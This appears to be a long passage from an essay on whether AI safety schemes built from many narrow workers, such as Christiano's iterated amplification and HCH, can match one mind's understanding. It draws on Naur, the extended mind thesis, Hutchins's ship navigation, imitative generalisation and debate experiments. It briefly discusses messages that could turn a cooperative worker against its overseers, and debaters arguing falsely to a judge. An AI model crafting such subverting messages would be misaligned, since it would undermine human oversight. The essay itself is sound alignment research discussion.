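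Byrnes compares this to a meeting where someone sits quietly until a colleague suggests an idea, then says he tried it last week and it didn't work. In factored cognition, each worker presents a report and leaves, so the person who could have warned against a bad idea is gone by the time it comes up. Harth agrees that this is a problem but not that it is necessarily unsolvable. The obvious solution would be to show every new note to everyone who has ever worked on the problem, but for 1,000 notes and 1,000 workers that means a million readings, and the workers would no longer be narrow.

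Byrnes had seen the same thing in engineering. In his experience, the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change an algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once somebody realised that the team had misunderstood the customer's needs. Teams of ten coped by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding largely overlapped. He was sure that replacing them with a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project. This is only one engineer's experience, but it describes well what integrated understanding is and how ten people can share it.

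### Whether companies show what people cannot divide

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who has worked at several start-ups, thinks companies are evidence against dividing problems. He called his argument a rant and said his considered view was usually kinder. He accepts that people can divide some problems well, as on a production line, but denies that they can do it in general. He argues that good interfaces between parts of a problem are hard to find, and that anyone who could reliably find them would make a great deal of money.

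One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but doesn't know the law, so she relies on a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually get a better contract than the two of them together. He has seen the same with product designers who can also program. Hiring more help doesn't always solve the problem, because someone who can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts.

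Wentworth adds that a safety scheme built on division can fail if people cannot divide just one sub-problem. If a project has 100 sub-problems and each has a 99 per cent chance of dividing well, the chance that they all will is only about 37 per cent. However, a sub-problem that doesn't divide is harmless if one worker can finish it in a single turn.

Dai objected that people in companies want different things, whereas copies of one cooperative worker would not. Economic theories of why firms exist and where markets are inefficient depend on conflicting interests, such as an employee's reason to exaggerate their own contribution. Without those conflicts, most of the inefficiency in the theories goes away. Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal. Another commenter had lived in a shared house during the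 pandemic where everyone trusted the others to be honest about their exposure to infection. They still spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed to charge each person for the risk they brought home. People could then see how much their choices affected the others, which good intentions alone had not shown them.

Dai answered that this kind of work may not matter much in HCH, where labour is free and unlimited. Wentworth accepted that copies of one AI have an advantage over employees, because once someone works out an elaborate way of cooperating, every copy can use it. Dai is right that conflicting interests make companies an unreliable guide. But the contract example doesn't depend on conflict, since the owner and her lawyer may both want the best contract possible.

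### Programs whose authors have left

Computer programs are a useful test because almost everything about them is in writing. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) describes how one group of programmers, group A, wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. They had the annotated program, a lot of written discussion of its design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B ignored features that the documents discussed at length and proposed patches that would have ruined the design. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

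Group B finished its compiler successfully. Other programmers later took it over without any help from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but many kinds of additions had made that structure useless.

Naur, a Danish computer scientist, concluded that programmers mainly produce a "theory" and that the program text is secondary. He took the term from Ryle and used it for the knowledge that lets people do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory know what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it was written that way. They can also see which existing feature a proposed new one resembles. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this resemblance, just as none could capture the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. He also held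 that a theory has no natural parts and no natural order. If he was right, a manager can't divide the theory among workers the way they can divide the program.

Naur went as far as to say that programmers could not possibly recover a program's theory from its documents alone. Miller, in an essay on Naur, calls this the "incommunicability thesis" and notes that it has received less praise than the rest of Naur's view. Naur himself weakened it almost immediately, warning that recovery would be costly and might produce a different theory. His examples support at most this weaker claim. He gives only two, and the second is about programmers who installed a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. They had worked on it for years and could easily clear up problems that customers could not solve even with the full documentation.

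*Holding A Theory* criticises Naur for encouraging readers to picture each programmer alone with a theory. Yet Naur says a team possesses the theory, and newcomers learn it by working closely with people who already have it. Group A was several people. Part of their advice to group B was comments, possibly quite short, on written proposals. Even a narrow interface may work well if the person at one end understands the whole program.

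### Whether one person can tell another what they understand

A worker who has an insight may not be able to pass it on in a message. Philosophers have debated a version of this problem under the heading of testimony, which means learning something because somebody tells you. Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, says the standard view is that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Linda Zagzebski holds that one person cannot give understanding to another, except in the sense that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce it. Alison Hills argues that understanding includes an ability to draw conclusions about new cases. For example, someone who understands that a heavy brick broke the window can infer that a raindrop would not have broken it. Hills thinks that being told something is normally not enough to give a person an ability.

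In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that faulty wiring burned their house down. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't understand why the house burned down because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that the result depends on what the listener already understands. An experienced boxer who has only fought right-handers can learn how to beat a left-hander from one sentence telling her to do the same as usual but counter the left hand instead of the right. The new fact fits into connections she has already grasped. A beginner who hears the same sentence still has to practise. Boyd accepts that nobody is likely to pick up a whole subject, such as quantum mechanics, from a single conversation.

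Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, doubts that understanding differs from facts and skills in how it can be passed on. People who think that understanding cannot be transmitted believe that it always arrives in pieces, like a corkscrew the recipient has to put together. Grimm points out that ordinary facts need assembly too. Telling Robin that "phonemes can take variant allophones" gives her no knowledge if she doesn't know what phonemes and allophones are. People can easily pass on facts, skills and understanding with the right preparation, but may fail to pass on any of them without it.

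Boyd and Grimm have the stronger argument, and it shows how much Yudkowsky's example depends on the workers' ignorance. Workers who know only arithmetic could not absorb an insight about training neural networks from a page of text, but experts in machine learning might. However, Boyd and Grimm explain only how understanding can spread once somebody has it, not how a group of narrow workers would reach it in the first place.

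### One mind or one long process

Yudkowsky conceded that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano would partly remove the difficulty and could "do nice things". Such a civilisation would contain many minds. Naur's group A and Byrnes's engineers were also groups, and they understood their projects well enough to see how one part affected another. So these arguments don't show that a breakthrough needs one mind. Wentworth's contract example shows that one person with two kinds of expertise may do better than two specialists, but it doesn't rule out that the specialists could match that person, given enough time together.

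The process can also include breaks. A mathematician who spends a year on a problem also sleeps, teaches and goes on holiday. When she comes back, she still has the habits she built up, and things she learned months ago can occur to her unprompted. Yudkowsky's workers lose both when their day ends.

A scientist who forgot each day's work overnight but could read all her old notes in the morning would be one mind with access to everything. She would still spend more and more of each day reading, and would never develop a skill that takes longer than a day to learn. A dozen colleagues who worked together for a year would be better placed, even though none of them would know everything the others knew. The case against narrow workers therefore mostly supports a long process in which people keep learning and can draw on the whole problem. It leaves open how much of that process has to happen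 in anyone's head. The scientist would lose much less overnight if she could find the right page as easily as other people remember a fact.

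## The view that notes and shared representations can replace one mind's memory

A scientist who forgot each day's work but kept excellent notes would resemble Otto, a fictional character in *The Extended Mind* by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and walks there. Inga hears the same news, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. On this view, stored information is a belief because of the role it plays in someone's life, and it can play that role even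 when it is stored outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers lead up to Otto with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head, but only about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so they are using the screen to think. Clark and Chalmers propose that something outside the head is part of thinking if it does a job that people would call thinking had it happened inside.

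Gertler separates this claim about processing from the more contentious claim that a person's beliefs can lie outside the brain. People who want to divide up a transport plan could rely on the claim about processing alone, because they need the notes to function as a planner's memory would, whether or not the notes contain anybody's beliefs.

### Otto, a stranger and an earlier copy

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case convincing. When the notebook could help, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can easily get the information in it. He automatically believes what he finds there. The information is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure that a belief needs this last feature, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing.

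A narrow worker reads a stranger's note instead of relying on memory. An AI agent may read a file that an earlier copy of itself wrote before its context filled up.

| Condition | Otto with his notebook | A worker with a stranger's note | An AI agent with an earlier copy's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly available | Yes | Only during one short task | Yes, if the software loads the file every time |
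| Easily consulted | Yes | Only if the writer foresaw what the worker would need | Yes for a short file, less so for a long one |
| Trusted on sight | Yes | Not safely | Only safely if nobody else can change the file |
| Endorsed earlier | Yes, by Otto | No, only by the stranger | By a copy with the same training |

If Otto had looked something up once in a guidebook, Clark and Chalmers would be much less willing to say he already believed it. The stranger's note is like that guidebook. The worker may depend on it completely for fifteen minutes and never see it again, so they don't get to know it as Otto knows his notebook.

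A note can also be hard to use even when it is at hand. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. They accept that she believes what she can retrieve, but would hesitate to say so if she had to struggle and often failed. A worker reading a stranger's abbreviations could easily have the same trouble. Otto writes for himself, so his reader shares his habits. Roughly the same is true of an AI agent, because its next copy will probably interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way.

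Inga's memories can come to her unprompted. She might walk past 53rd Street and suddenly remember the exhibition, while Otto would need a reason to open his notebook. Byrnes's colleague who speaks up only when he hears a bad idea has the same advantage over a written report. Clark and Chalmers do allow other people to serve as someone's memory. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife Nell went with him to 36 championship weekends in a row and recognised people for him in the crowded lobbies. She could supply a name before he knew he needed it, but a narrow worker has nobody to do this for them.

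Automatic trust in notes helps Otto but is dangerous in a scheme meant to be safe. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. Christiano worried about messages that turn a cooperative worker against the people it serves, and workers who accepted every note as Otto does would pass such a message on. Checking each note would make them safer, but the notes would then work less like memory.

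### Whether a notebook is memory

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. In their view, a mathematician's pencil helps with a sum but doesn't think. They also hold that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink marks have meaning only because readers agree on what they stand for. Clark replies that what matters is how the information guides behaviour, and that he never treated connection alone as enough. He adds that some thoughts also get their meaning from convention, such as a mental picture of a Venn diagram's overlapping circles.

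Robert Rupert objects that Otto's notebook doesn't behave like human memory. People remember a pair of words better if they invented the link between them, and they find it harder to learn a new partner for a word that already has one. The notebook shows neither effect. Rupert prefers to say that thinking stays in the head but depends heavily on its surroundings. Clark replies that an alien without these effects could still have a memory. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes a related point from Wilson and Clark, that the inner and outer parts of a process can be "highly distinct in nature, yet deeply integrated". Rupert also has a chapter on whether language extends the mind in *The Extended Mind*, a collection of responses edited by Menary (2010).

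Most of this dispute makes no difference to a group of narrow workers, who can use a notebook to choose the right tunnel whether or not philosophers call it part of a mind. Rupert's comparison matters more because it concerns what people can do afterwards. Someone who works out a connection for herself will probably remember it better than someone who reads it in a note. On the other hand, an old address in a notebook causes no trouble once Otto has crossed it out.

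A more serious difference for this purpose is that the address is a fact, and Otto already knows how to read, walk and cross a road. Like Hertzberg's assembly instructions, the notebook is useful only to a reader who already has the necessary skills. None of Clark and Chalmers's examples involves a record that gives its reader a missing skill. The Tetris button comes closest, since it rotates the shape for a player who might be bad at imagining the rotation.

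### How a ship's crew finds its position

Instruments can take over much more than a rotation. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist, boarded a US Navy ship in November 1980 to study what the operators of its steam engines knew. He recalls in the introduction to *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that the idea for the book came from a day on the navigation bridge. He belongs to a tradition called distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools coordinate work. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes this tradition from the extended mind thesis, which concerns when an outside resource becomes part of one person's mind.

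One person can navigate a large ship on the open sea. Near a port, the work may be too much for anyone to do alone, and a team of up to ten takes over. Bazerman's review in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996) describes how Hutchins's crew took the USS Palau, a helicopter carrier, through San Diego harbour. They usually repeated these steps every three minutes:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, look at three landmarks through a sight that also shows a compass scale.
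2. They read each landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees, over the intercom.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the bearings in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses the hoey, a tool like a protractor, to draw a line on the chart for each bearing.
5. The three lines cross to form a small triangle, and the plotter takes the ship to be inside it.

The chart and the hoey spare the plotter a fair amount of trigonometry. Let the ship be x miles east and y miles north of a fixed point, and let landmark i be at (xᵢ, yᵢ) with bearing θᵢ, measured clockwise from north. Each bearing gives an equation, (xᵢ − x) cos θᵢ = (yᵢ − y) sin θᵢ. Two equations are normally enough to find x and y. The plotter solves them by drawing a straight line for each and finding where the lines cross.

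The third line is there to catch mistakes. Two lines will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong, but a bad third line makes the triangle larger. For a landmark 6,000 yards away, a one-degree error moves the line by about 105 yards.

Such tools give people a different problem, one they can solve by recognising patterns and handling objects. Hutchins denied that the tools strengthen anyone's mental abilities. The crew also had a shortcut for finding the ship's speed in knots, in which the navigator takes the number of yards covered in three minutes and drops two zeros. This works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour, so a ship that covers 1,200 yards in three minutes is doing about 12 knots.

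Navigation on the Palau is good evidence for the view that notes and shared representations can replace one mind's memory. Bazerman stresses that nobody on the ship knew everything that was going on, yet the crew repeatedly found the ship's position. The chart also contained work by surveyors the crew had never met.

The interface was also extremely narrow, at least by the number of possible messages. A bearing in whole degrees has 360 possible values, so three bearings have 360³, or about 47 million, possible combinations. That is below the limit of 10⁸ possible messages that Christiano felt fairly safe about testing.

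But the crew relied on far more than the numbers. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, observed navigation teams on several ships and found that they had surprisingly high error rates but caught and corrected virtually all of the errors themselves. Beginners took bearings before moving on to jobs that used them, so the person who received a bad bearing had usually once taken bearings too. Crew members also noticed mistakes by watching and overhearing each other. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* points out that the work areas were close enough together for senior staff to oversee the others.

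In one case, a ship lay directly west of its harbour at noon, and a beginner had to work out how much further west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour, which would have left no time to return. A more experienced man saw the marks on the chart and objected. If the ship was an hour from harbour at noon, it could go west for another hour and a half and then need two and a half hours to get back. The expert could see from the marks how the beginner was thinking, which he could not have seen from a one-line answer.

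The people taking bearings were the closest to narrow workers. Seifert and Hutchins call them "meter readers" because they often read out digits without thinking about the direction the digits stood for. As a result, they passed on errors that they knew enough to catch. Seifert and Hutchins suggest showing them the whole compass circle instead of part of it, so that an implausible reading would stand out, but also warn that someone who knows what to expect may misread the scale to match. A worker who knows less gives a more independent reading, which is useful for some jobs.

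Finding a ship's position is also routine. Sailors had centuries to work out which measurements they needed and to build instruments for them, whereas a group facing a new problem may have nothing like a chart to work from. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book alongside Keller and Bazerman, expected this objection and replied that historians have traced discoveries to whole scientific communities and their instruments. That supports the view that many minds can make a discovery, but scientists in a community can read each other's work, visit each other and argue for years. When a major piece of equipment failed, the Palau's crew did invent a new way of working, but they could talk to each other throughout.

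### Ordinary thinking as a series of short summaries

Rafael Harth argues more generally that narrow interfaces are natural. In his view, solving part of a problem differs from thinking about it for an hour because the useful result of a good sub-problem is short. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour learns many things that she couldn't easily summarise, but if she asks a friend to examine one move, the friend may only need to tell her that it is terrible.

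Harth uses a program of 900,000 lines to show the value of dividing work into parts whose connections can be described briefly. If an amateur can write 50 lines an hour, the project should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred people working 30 hours a week. He thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line becomes harder to write as the program grows. If the program instead divides into three such parts, each team has a job only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. Harth admits that real projects seldom divide so well, and that finding the division is part of the work.

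He thinks people do the same thing in their own heads. Someone planning her day thinks of a trip to the supermarket as something that takes an hour and fills the fridge, and ignores the hundreds of small actions it requires. To multiply 12 by 17, a person may work out 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Nobody can attend to more than a few things at once, so even an expert must work with short summaries of most of what she knows. On this account, learning a subject largely means finding summaries that let the learner stop thinking about the details.

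No mind holds a large problem in full detail at any moment, which weakens the claim that a breakthrough needs one mind holding the whole problem. However, an expert can recall the details behind her own summaries. If the supermarket is closed, for example, she immediately remembers another shop. A worker who receives a summary can recover the details only if it comes with a pointer to them and the worker has time to follow it.

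Harth himself came to doubt that HCH, the tree of people consulting copies of themselves, would be superhumanly capable. People solve problems by switching between asking and answering questions, rather than dividing a problem once and then solving the parts, and each answer helps them ask a better question. In his simplest model, each answered question increases a person's understanding by a fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. Twenty questions that add 10 per cent each multiply it by about 6.7, while a million questions that add only 0.01 per cent each multiply it by roughly 10⁴³. The last figure isn't a literal estimate, and Harth notes that real progress comes in jumps, but the model shows how a person with a long life could come to understand more than one with much better help and a short life.

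A perfect shared record would remove this advantage. If every worker could start with everything the previous one understood, 50,000 workers asking twenty questions each would get through the same million questions. Harth doubts this would work, because each worker has to turn what they understand into text and the next has to turn that text back into understanding.

### Writing down what a model would learn

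Paul Christiano proposed an enormous record of this kind in 2020, in a scheme he called "learning the prior". Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, later explained a simpler version called imitative generalisation. An AI model normally stores what it learns from data as millions or billions of numbers that people can't read. The proposal is to look for a text that would let people make predictions as good as the model's.

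In Barnes's example, people want to identify dog breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is standing on snow, and a new set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", and then fail on the new set. Imitative generalisation looks for notes, Z, that score highest on:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

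Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see any photographs. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that someone who trusts the notes would give to the correct label y for photograph x, and Σ sums over all the labelled photographs. "Huskies have white at the bottom" and "huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like" fit those photographs equally well, so only their plausibility separates their scores. If people find the second 10,000 times as plausible, its score is higher by about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. People then use the highest-scoring notes to label some of the new photographs, and a model trained to imitate their judgements labels the rest.

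This suits narrow workers because each needs to look at only one photograph. The notes can be far longer than anyone could read. Christiano imagined a library of facts and advice, perhaps trillions of words long, from which AI systems would bring people the passages they needed. Another model could produce each part of the library on request, so nobody would have to store it. Barnes argues that without such a library, a tree of workers might have to go through all the original data again whenever a question depended on it.

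Text may still be the wrong format. Barnes points out that explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples, and that people who follow written descriptions may do worse than a system that recognises patterns without words. A blind person with only written instructions would have to work through a photograph pixel by pixel. Barnes therefore considers using a labelled neural network as the notes. One part of the network might be labelled as responding to dogs' ears, and a person could use that part without knowing how it works. As with Hutchins's chart, an instrument would do what the reader cannot. But somebody would have to check that a part labelled "husky" detects huskies rather than snow.

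Christiano conceded that even if the basic method worked, its forecasts would not be as good as those of a person who had spent years practising on the data. He hoped to close the gap by having trees of AI-assisted workers judge and use the notes. He later said that notes good enough to compete with a neural network might have to be about as large as the network and look a lot like it. Barnes presented the idea as a research proposal with serious open questions. The proposal shows how far people might take written records, but it gives no evidence yet that a text can replace practice.

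### Notes that can answer questions

Clark has since applied his view to generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that people naturally build "hybrid thinking systems", and should judge the threats and promises of AI with that in mind. In an interview quoted by Downes (2025), he says that outside information belongs to someone's extended mind if it is properly integrated with the knowledge in their brain. He expects personalised AI to make this routine.

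He told New Scientist, however, that people who rely on online AI are vulnerable if those services become unavailable. An outage would break the condition that the aid is always there, as Otto's notebook is. He also accepted that "offloading begets offloading", meaning that people who use their brains less may hand over even more. That would be a particular problem for anyone whose job is to judge whether a note is right.

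*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) uses drawing and writing with AI to argue that generative AI needs a new concept, one that relates a person's intentions to the tools that extend their mind. It also discusses the risk that people's creative abilities will waste away. Unlike Otto's notebook, which only gives him back what he put in, an AI system can write something that its user never thought of, let alone endorsed. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes students who reconsider an assumption or ask a new question after reading such a reply.

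A record that a narrow worker could query would solve some of the problems with a stranger's note. The worker could ask what an abbreviation meant or whether anyone had already tried an idea. An AI system could also fill in things the writer left out, but only if it had learned them in training.

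## The view that unwritten skill can be trained into each narrow worker

If an expert's intuition won't fit into a message, each worker could be trained to have it beforehand. Hospitals already work a little like this. A radiologist may see one scan and a two-line request from a doctor she has never met, and her report may be just as short. She has spent years learning to read scans, so neither the request nor the report has to contain that skill. A transport scheme could likewise keep its page-sized questions if everyone who answered them had a planner's trained judgement.

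Training unwritten skill into each narrow worker is more practical with AI than with people. A second radiologist needs as many years of training as the first, but a company can copy a trained AI model onto as many computers as it can afford, and every copy has the same skill.

### How training passes on a skill

An AI model can learn to translate French into English without anyone writing down how to do it. Developers collect French sentences, x, and the English translations that people have made of them, y. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, θ, which start out random. For each pair, the model gives some probability P(y | x, θ) to the human translation. Training reduces the total

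L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x, θ)

where Σ sums over all the pairs. A human translation to which the model gives a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9 to the total, while one at one in ten adds only 2.3. A computer calculates how L would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

The French word "esprit" can mean mind, wit or spirit. A translation model can learn to choose between these even if the people who translated its training sentences never stated a rule for choosing and its developers don't know French. More generally, OpenAI says that when nobody can write a formula for success at a task, people can often train a model by doing the task themselves or by judging the model's attempts.

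Training a model on an expert's work partly answers Polanyi. He thought a learner needs practice as well as description, and training is a kind of practice. The expert still can't say what she knows, but the model learns from what she does. But the model's weights are no easier to read than her intuition, so nobody can check the skill step by step. Developers also need a great many examples, which exist for translated sentences but not for decades of transport planning. And a model that learned from whole sentences may need a whole sentence to work on, which is a serious problem if its job is to look at fragments.

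### A translator who may not read the sentence

Wei Dai raised this problem with Christiano in 2018. He asked how iterated amplification could match the best machine translator, even if the human expert in the scheme translated better than the machine. An expert who sees only one word can think of contexts that would make it ambiguous, but she isn't allowed to know whether any of them applies.

Christiano had already accepted some loss of skill. In *Universality and security amplification*, he considers the extreme case, in which repeated splitting may leave an agent that "doesn't know French at all" and can only suggest looking in a dictionary.

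Dai could think of only one way for narrow workers to match the machine. They could do its arithmetic by hand, each acting as a "human transistor" and ignoring what the words meant. That would make the expert's fluency useless. Christiano replied that the workers needn't copy the machine, because they could use a different method that turned the sentence into an explicit record of its meaning and then turned the record into the other language. Dai asked to see this done and supplied a twenty-word sentence. Its subject is "Some of the undisciplined children in his class", and the rest tells us that they "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano sketched these steps:

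1. A worker who holds a pointer to the sentence considers every way of cutting it in two. Twenty words allow 19 cuts.
2. For each cut, other workers list the plausible meanings of each part. They can cut up their own part in the same way.
3. Someone takes each possible pairing of a meaning from the left with a meaning from the right, and asks what the two would mean together.
4. Further workers judge how plausible each combined meaning is. They might ask what would follow if it were true, how else a speaker could have put it, or whether anyone is likely to want to say it.

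The workers record meanings with pointers. One note might read "the first part refers to y", and another "the second part requires its subject to satisfy w". The worker who combines them writes that y satisfies w, without learning that y stands for children or that w is about sitting still.

Christiano warned that the full tree is exponentially slow. If every cut of every phrase raises new questions, a phrase of n words leads to 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about what phrases mean. For the 20-word example sentence, that is about 1.16 billion. A system that stored its answers would need to answer only 210 questions, one for each run of consecutive words, but each would still require the judgements in steps 3 and 4.

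Dai had chosen the sentence because it is subtly ambiguous. Christiano guessed that the less obvious reading was that the undisciplined children tended to be restless, rather than that some were restless and others were not. He thought his workers would have to go much deeper to find it, and might need to search a very large database for similar uses or look for nearby meanings that a writer could have confused with the literal one. A fluent reader may pick the more likely reading without noticing the other.

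### A harder skill on the way, and mistakes nobody can trace

Dai objected that translating this way requires linguistics. In 2018 machines could learn to translate from pairs of sentences, but he knew of none that could learn enough linguistics to rebuild that ability from explicit principles. The workers might therefore have to master a harder skill to achieve an easier one. He gave a similar example from physics. A machine might learn from examples to predict some property of a molecule, whereas workers who broke the prediction into steps would have to simulate the molecule's quantum mechanics, which they would first have to discover if they didn't know it.

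Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification, but said the workers would not need quantum mechanics, because they only have to find whatever pattern the ordinary model would have found. Sometimes that pattern will be a rule of thumb that works for no reason anyone can detect, and then people will need a separate argument that it is safe to use. Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't train an ordinary model on the measurements and consult it, and Christiano said that things could end up that way. Consulting such a model would probably give good predictions, but it would also put an unreadable skill back into a process meant to replace such skills with steps people could follow.

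Language models can now both translate and explain grammar, so using linguistics to translate looks less roundabout than it did in 2018. But that doesn't mean a model would translate as well by working through explicit grammar as by reading the sentence directly.

Dai also worried about how the system would learn from its mistakes. When a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training can calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the error, then adjust the weights. A tree of workers has no such procedure, and its human expert doesn't change. Dai imagined translating an ambiguous sentence into a language that forces the translator to choose one of two meanings. One large group of workers estimates how likely meaning A is, another does the same for B, and the system chooses the wrong one. Somebody then has to find which of perhaps thousands of small answers caused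 the error. A programmer debugging translation software can check whether an intermediate result sounds right, but that requires a feel for the language, which the workers have had to do without.

William Saunders suggested starting at the top, where the correct answer is now known. A worker there could ask how each sub-answer should have differed to improve the final answer, then pass those corrections down. One pass would take about as long as the original translation. Dai replied that a mistake can have many possible sources when an answer depends on several others. If a verdict depends on 20 yes-or-no answers, there are about a million combinations of them, and many might explain the mistake. Saunders conceded that trying combinations could take exponential time, but he hoped that workers who understood a step could rule most of them out.

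Christiano expected to add the failure to a stored set of experiences and trust the workers to consult it next time, rather than repair the tree like this. That should help with a particular idiom. It is harder to see how it would help workers who lacked a whole concept, such as the difference between a sentence's literal meaning and what a speaker implies by it. Dai thought they would have to invent the concept themselves, which means doing original research in linguistics.

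### How much a worker may read

Workers can apply their trained intuition only to what they can read. A high-bandwidth overseer could read the sentence about the children and translate it. A low-bandwidth overseer may receive only messages from a limited set. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* applies Christiano's figures of 10⁸ (probably safe) and 10³⁰ (probably unsafe) to the size of that set, although he gave them for the number of sampled questions that might contain no attack.

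Picking one message out of N takes log₂ N bits of information, so the two limits are about 26.6 and 99.7 bits. Saunders converts these into 10 and 38 words by allowing roughly 2.6 bits a word, which is generous because it assumes that each word is highly predictable from the ones before. If any of 10,000 words may follow any other, each word carries 13.3 bits and the range shrinks to between two and seven words. Even at 2.6 bits a word, Dai's twenty-word sentence carries about 53 bits, so it is one of some 10¹⁶ possible messages, a hundred million times the limit that seemed fairly safe.

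Saunders points out that if a person can receive only 10⁸ different messages, somebody could record the person's answer to each one in a table and use the table instead. At 30 seconds an answer, this would take about 833,000 hours, or 400 years of full-time work, which 400 people could finish in one year. Anyone who doubts that a system built on such a table could do a task should therefore also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it.

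The table shows why a low-bandwidth system no longer learns from people how to reason. A translator uses her fluency when she reads a sentence, but few of the table's entries would be long enough to contain one. The rest of the skill has to come from the procedure for combining entries, which somebody must have worked out explicitly. Training each worker better hardly helps, because a brilliant translator asked about two words can do little more than a good dictionary. High-bandwidth workers keep their skill, but they can read messages that nobody has tested, so the system loses some of the safety that narrowness was meant to provide.

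### Recognising a picture from its pixels

Christiano thought that even seeing could be split into small tasks. He had played three rounds of a game, inspired by the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which two debaters try to convince a judge about a picture the judge can't see. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then support this by claiming that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at an angle of 60 degrees. The claims get smaller until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano found that an honest debater could win quite easily. He concluded that workers could probably follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

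OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) reported an experiment along these lines. The judge was a program that had learned to identify handwritten digits from six random non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then added two AI debaters that could see the whole image. Each named a digit in advance, one truthfully and one falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent.

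That is a large gain for a judge that still sees only six pixels. But the honest debater could pick out the revealing pixels because it saw the whole image, and nobody in a tree of narrow workers sees the whole image. A worker who has to build up from a few pixels doesn't know whether to look for an ear or a blade of grass. A commenter added that the game needs categories whose differences people can state. Most people can tell apart two friends who look alike but may be unable to say how, and in such cases an honest debater has no smaller claim to offer in support of its answer.

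Christiano treated the question as open. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One obstacle he listed was that important parts of thinking may be "too big to safely learn from a human, yet can't be safely decomposed". A commenter asked about creative insight, since people can't observe the mental searches that lead to it. Christiano thought this was the same case as translation. The commenter concluded that the scheme could be safe if it split tasks finely, or match the best AI if it didn't, but couldn't do both. Christiano answered that he was trying to compete with particular techniques, mainly AI that learns by trial and error, and that copying human expertise raised different problems. He was therefore not promising to match skills like the translator's.

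Dai won half of the prize money for an argument that extends the translation example to the workers' most basic job, understanding what the user meant and what would be helpful. This has to happen before anyone can divide up the request. People do it partly by intuition, with the whole request in front of them. A worker who sees only part of the request may take the words too literally without realising that they had another meaning.

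### What scientists tell each other but do not write down

Training can't pass on a skill that leaves no trace in the examples. Harry Collins, who describes three kinds of tacit knowledge, including one held by a community, thinks language models have this problem with science. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that new scientific ideas first develop in conversation among small groups of specialists. Newcomers learn from these conversations which ideas deserve attention. Language models learn mainly from text, so they get the settled results but miss most of the discussion.

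Their main example comes from a survey in Collins's *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*. In late 2010 a physicist at an established university sent Collins a paper arguing that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, could never work because its light travels through a vacuum. Collins emailed the paper to a dozen specialists, and ten replied. Only two had heard of the journal, only one had heard of the author, and none intended to study the paper further. One admitted that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, while another saw many signs that he was a crank. Detectors with vacuum light paths have since recorded gravitational waves many times, so the specialists were right.

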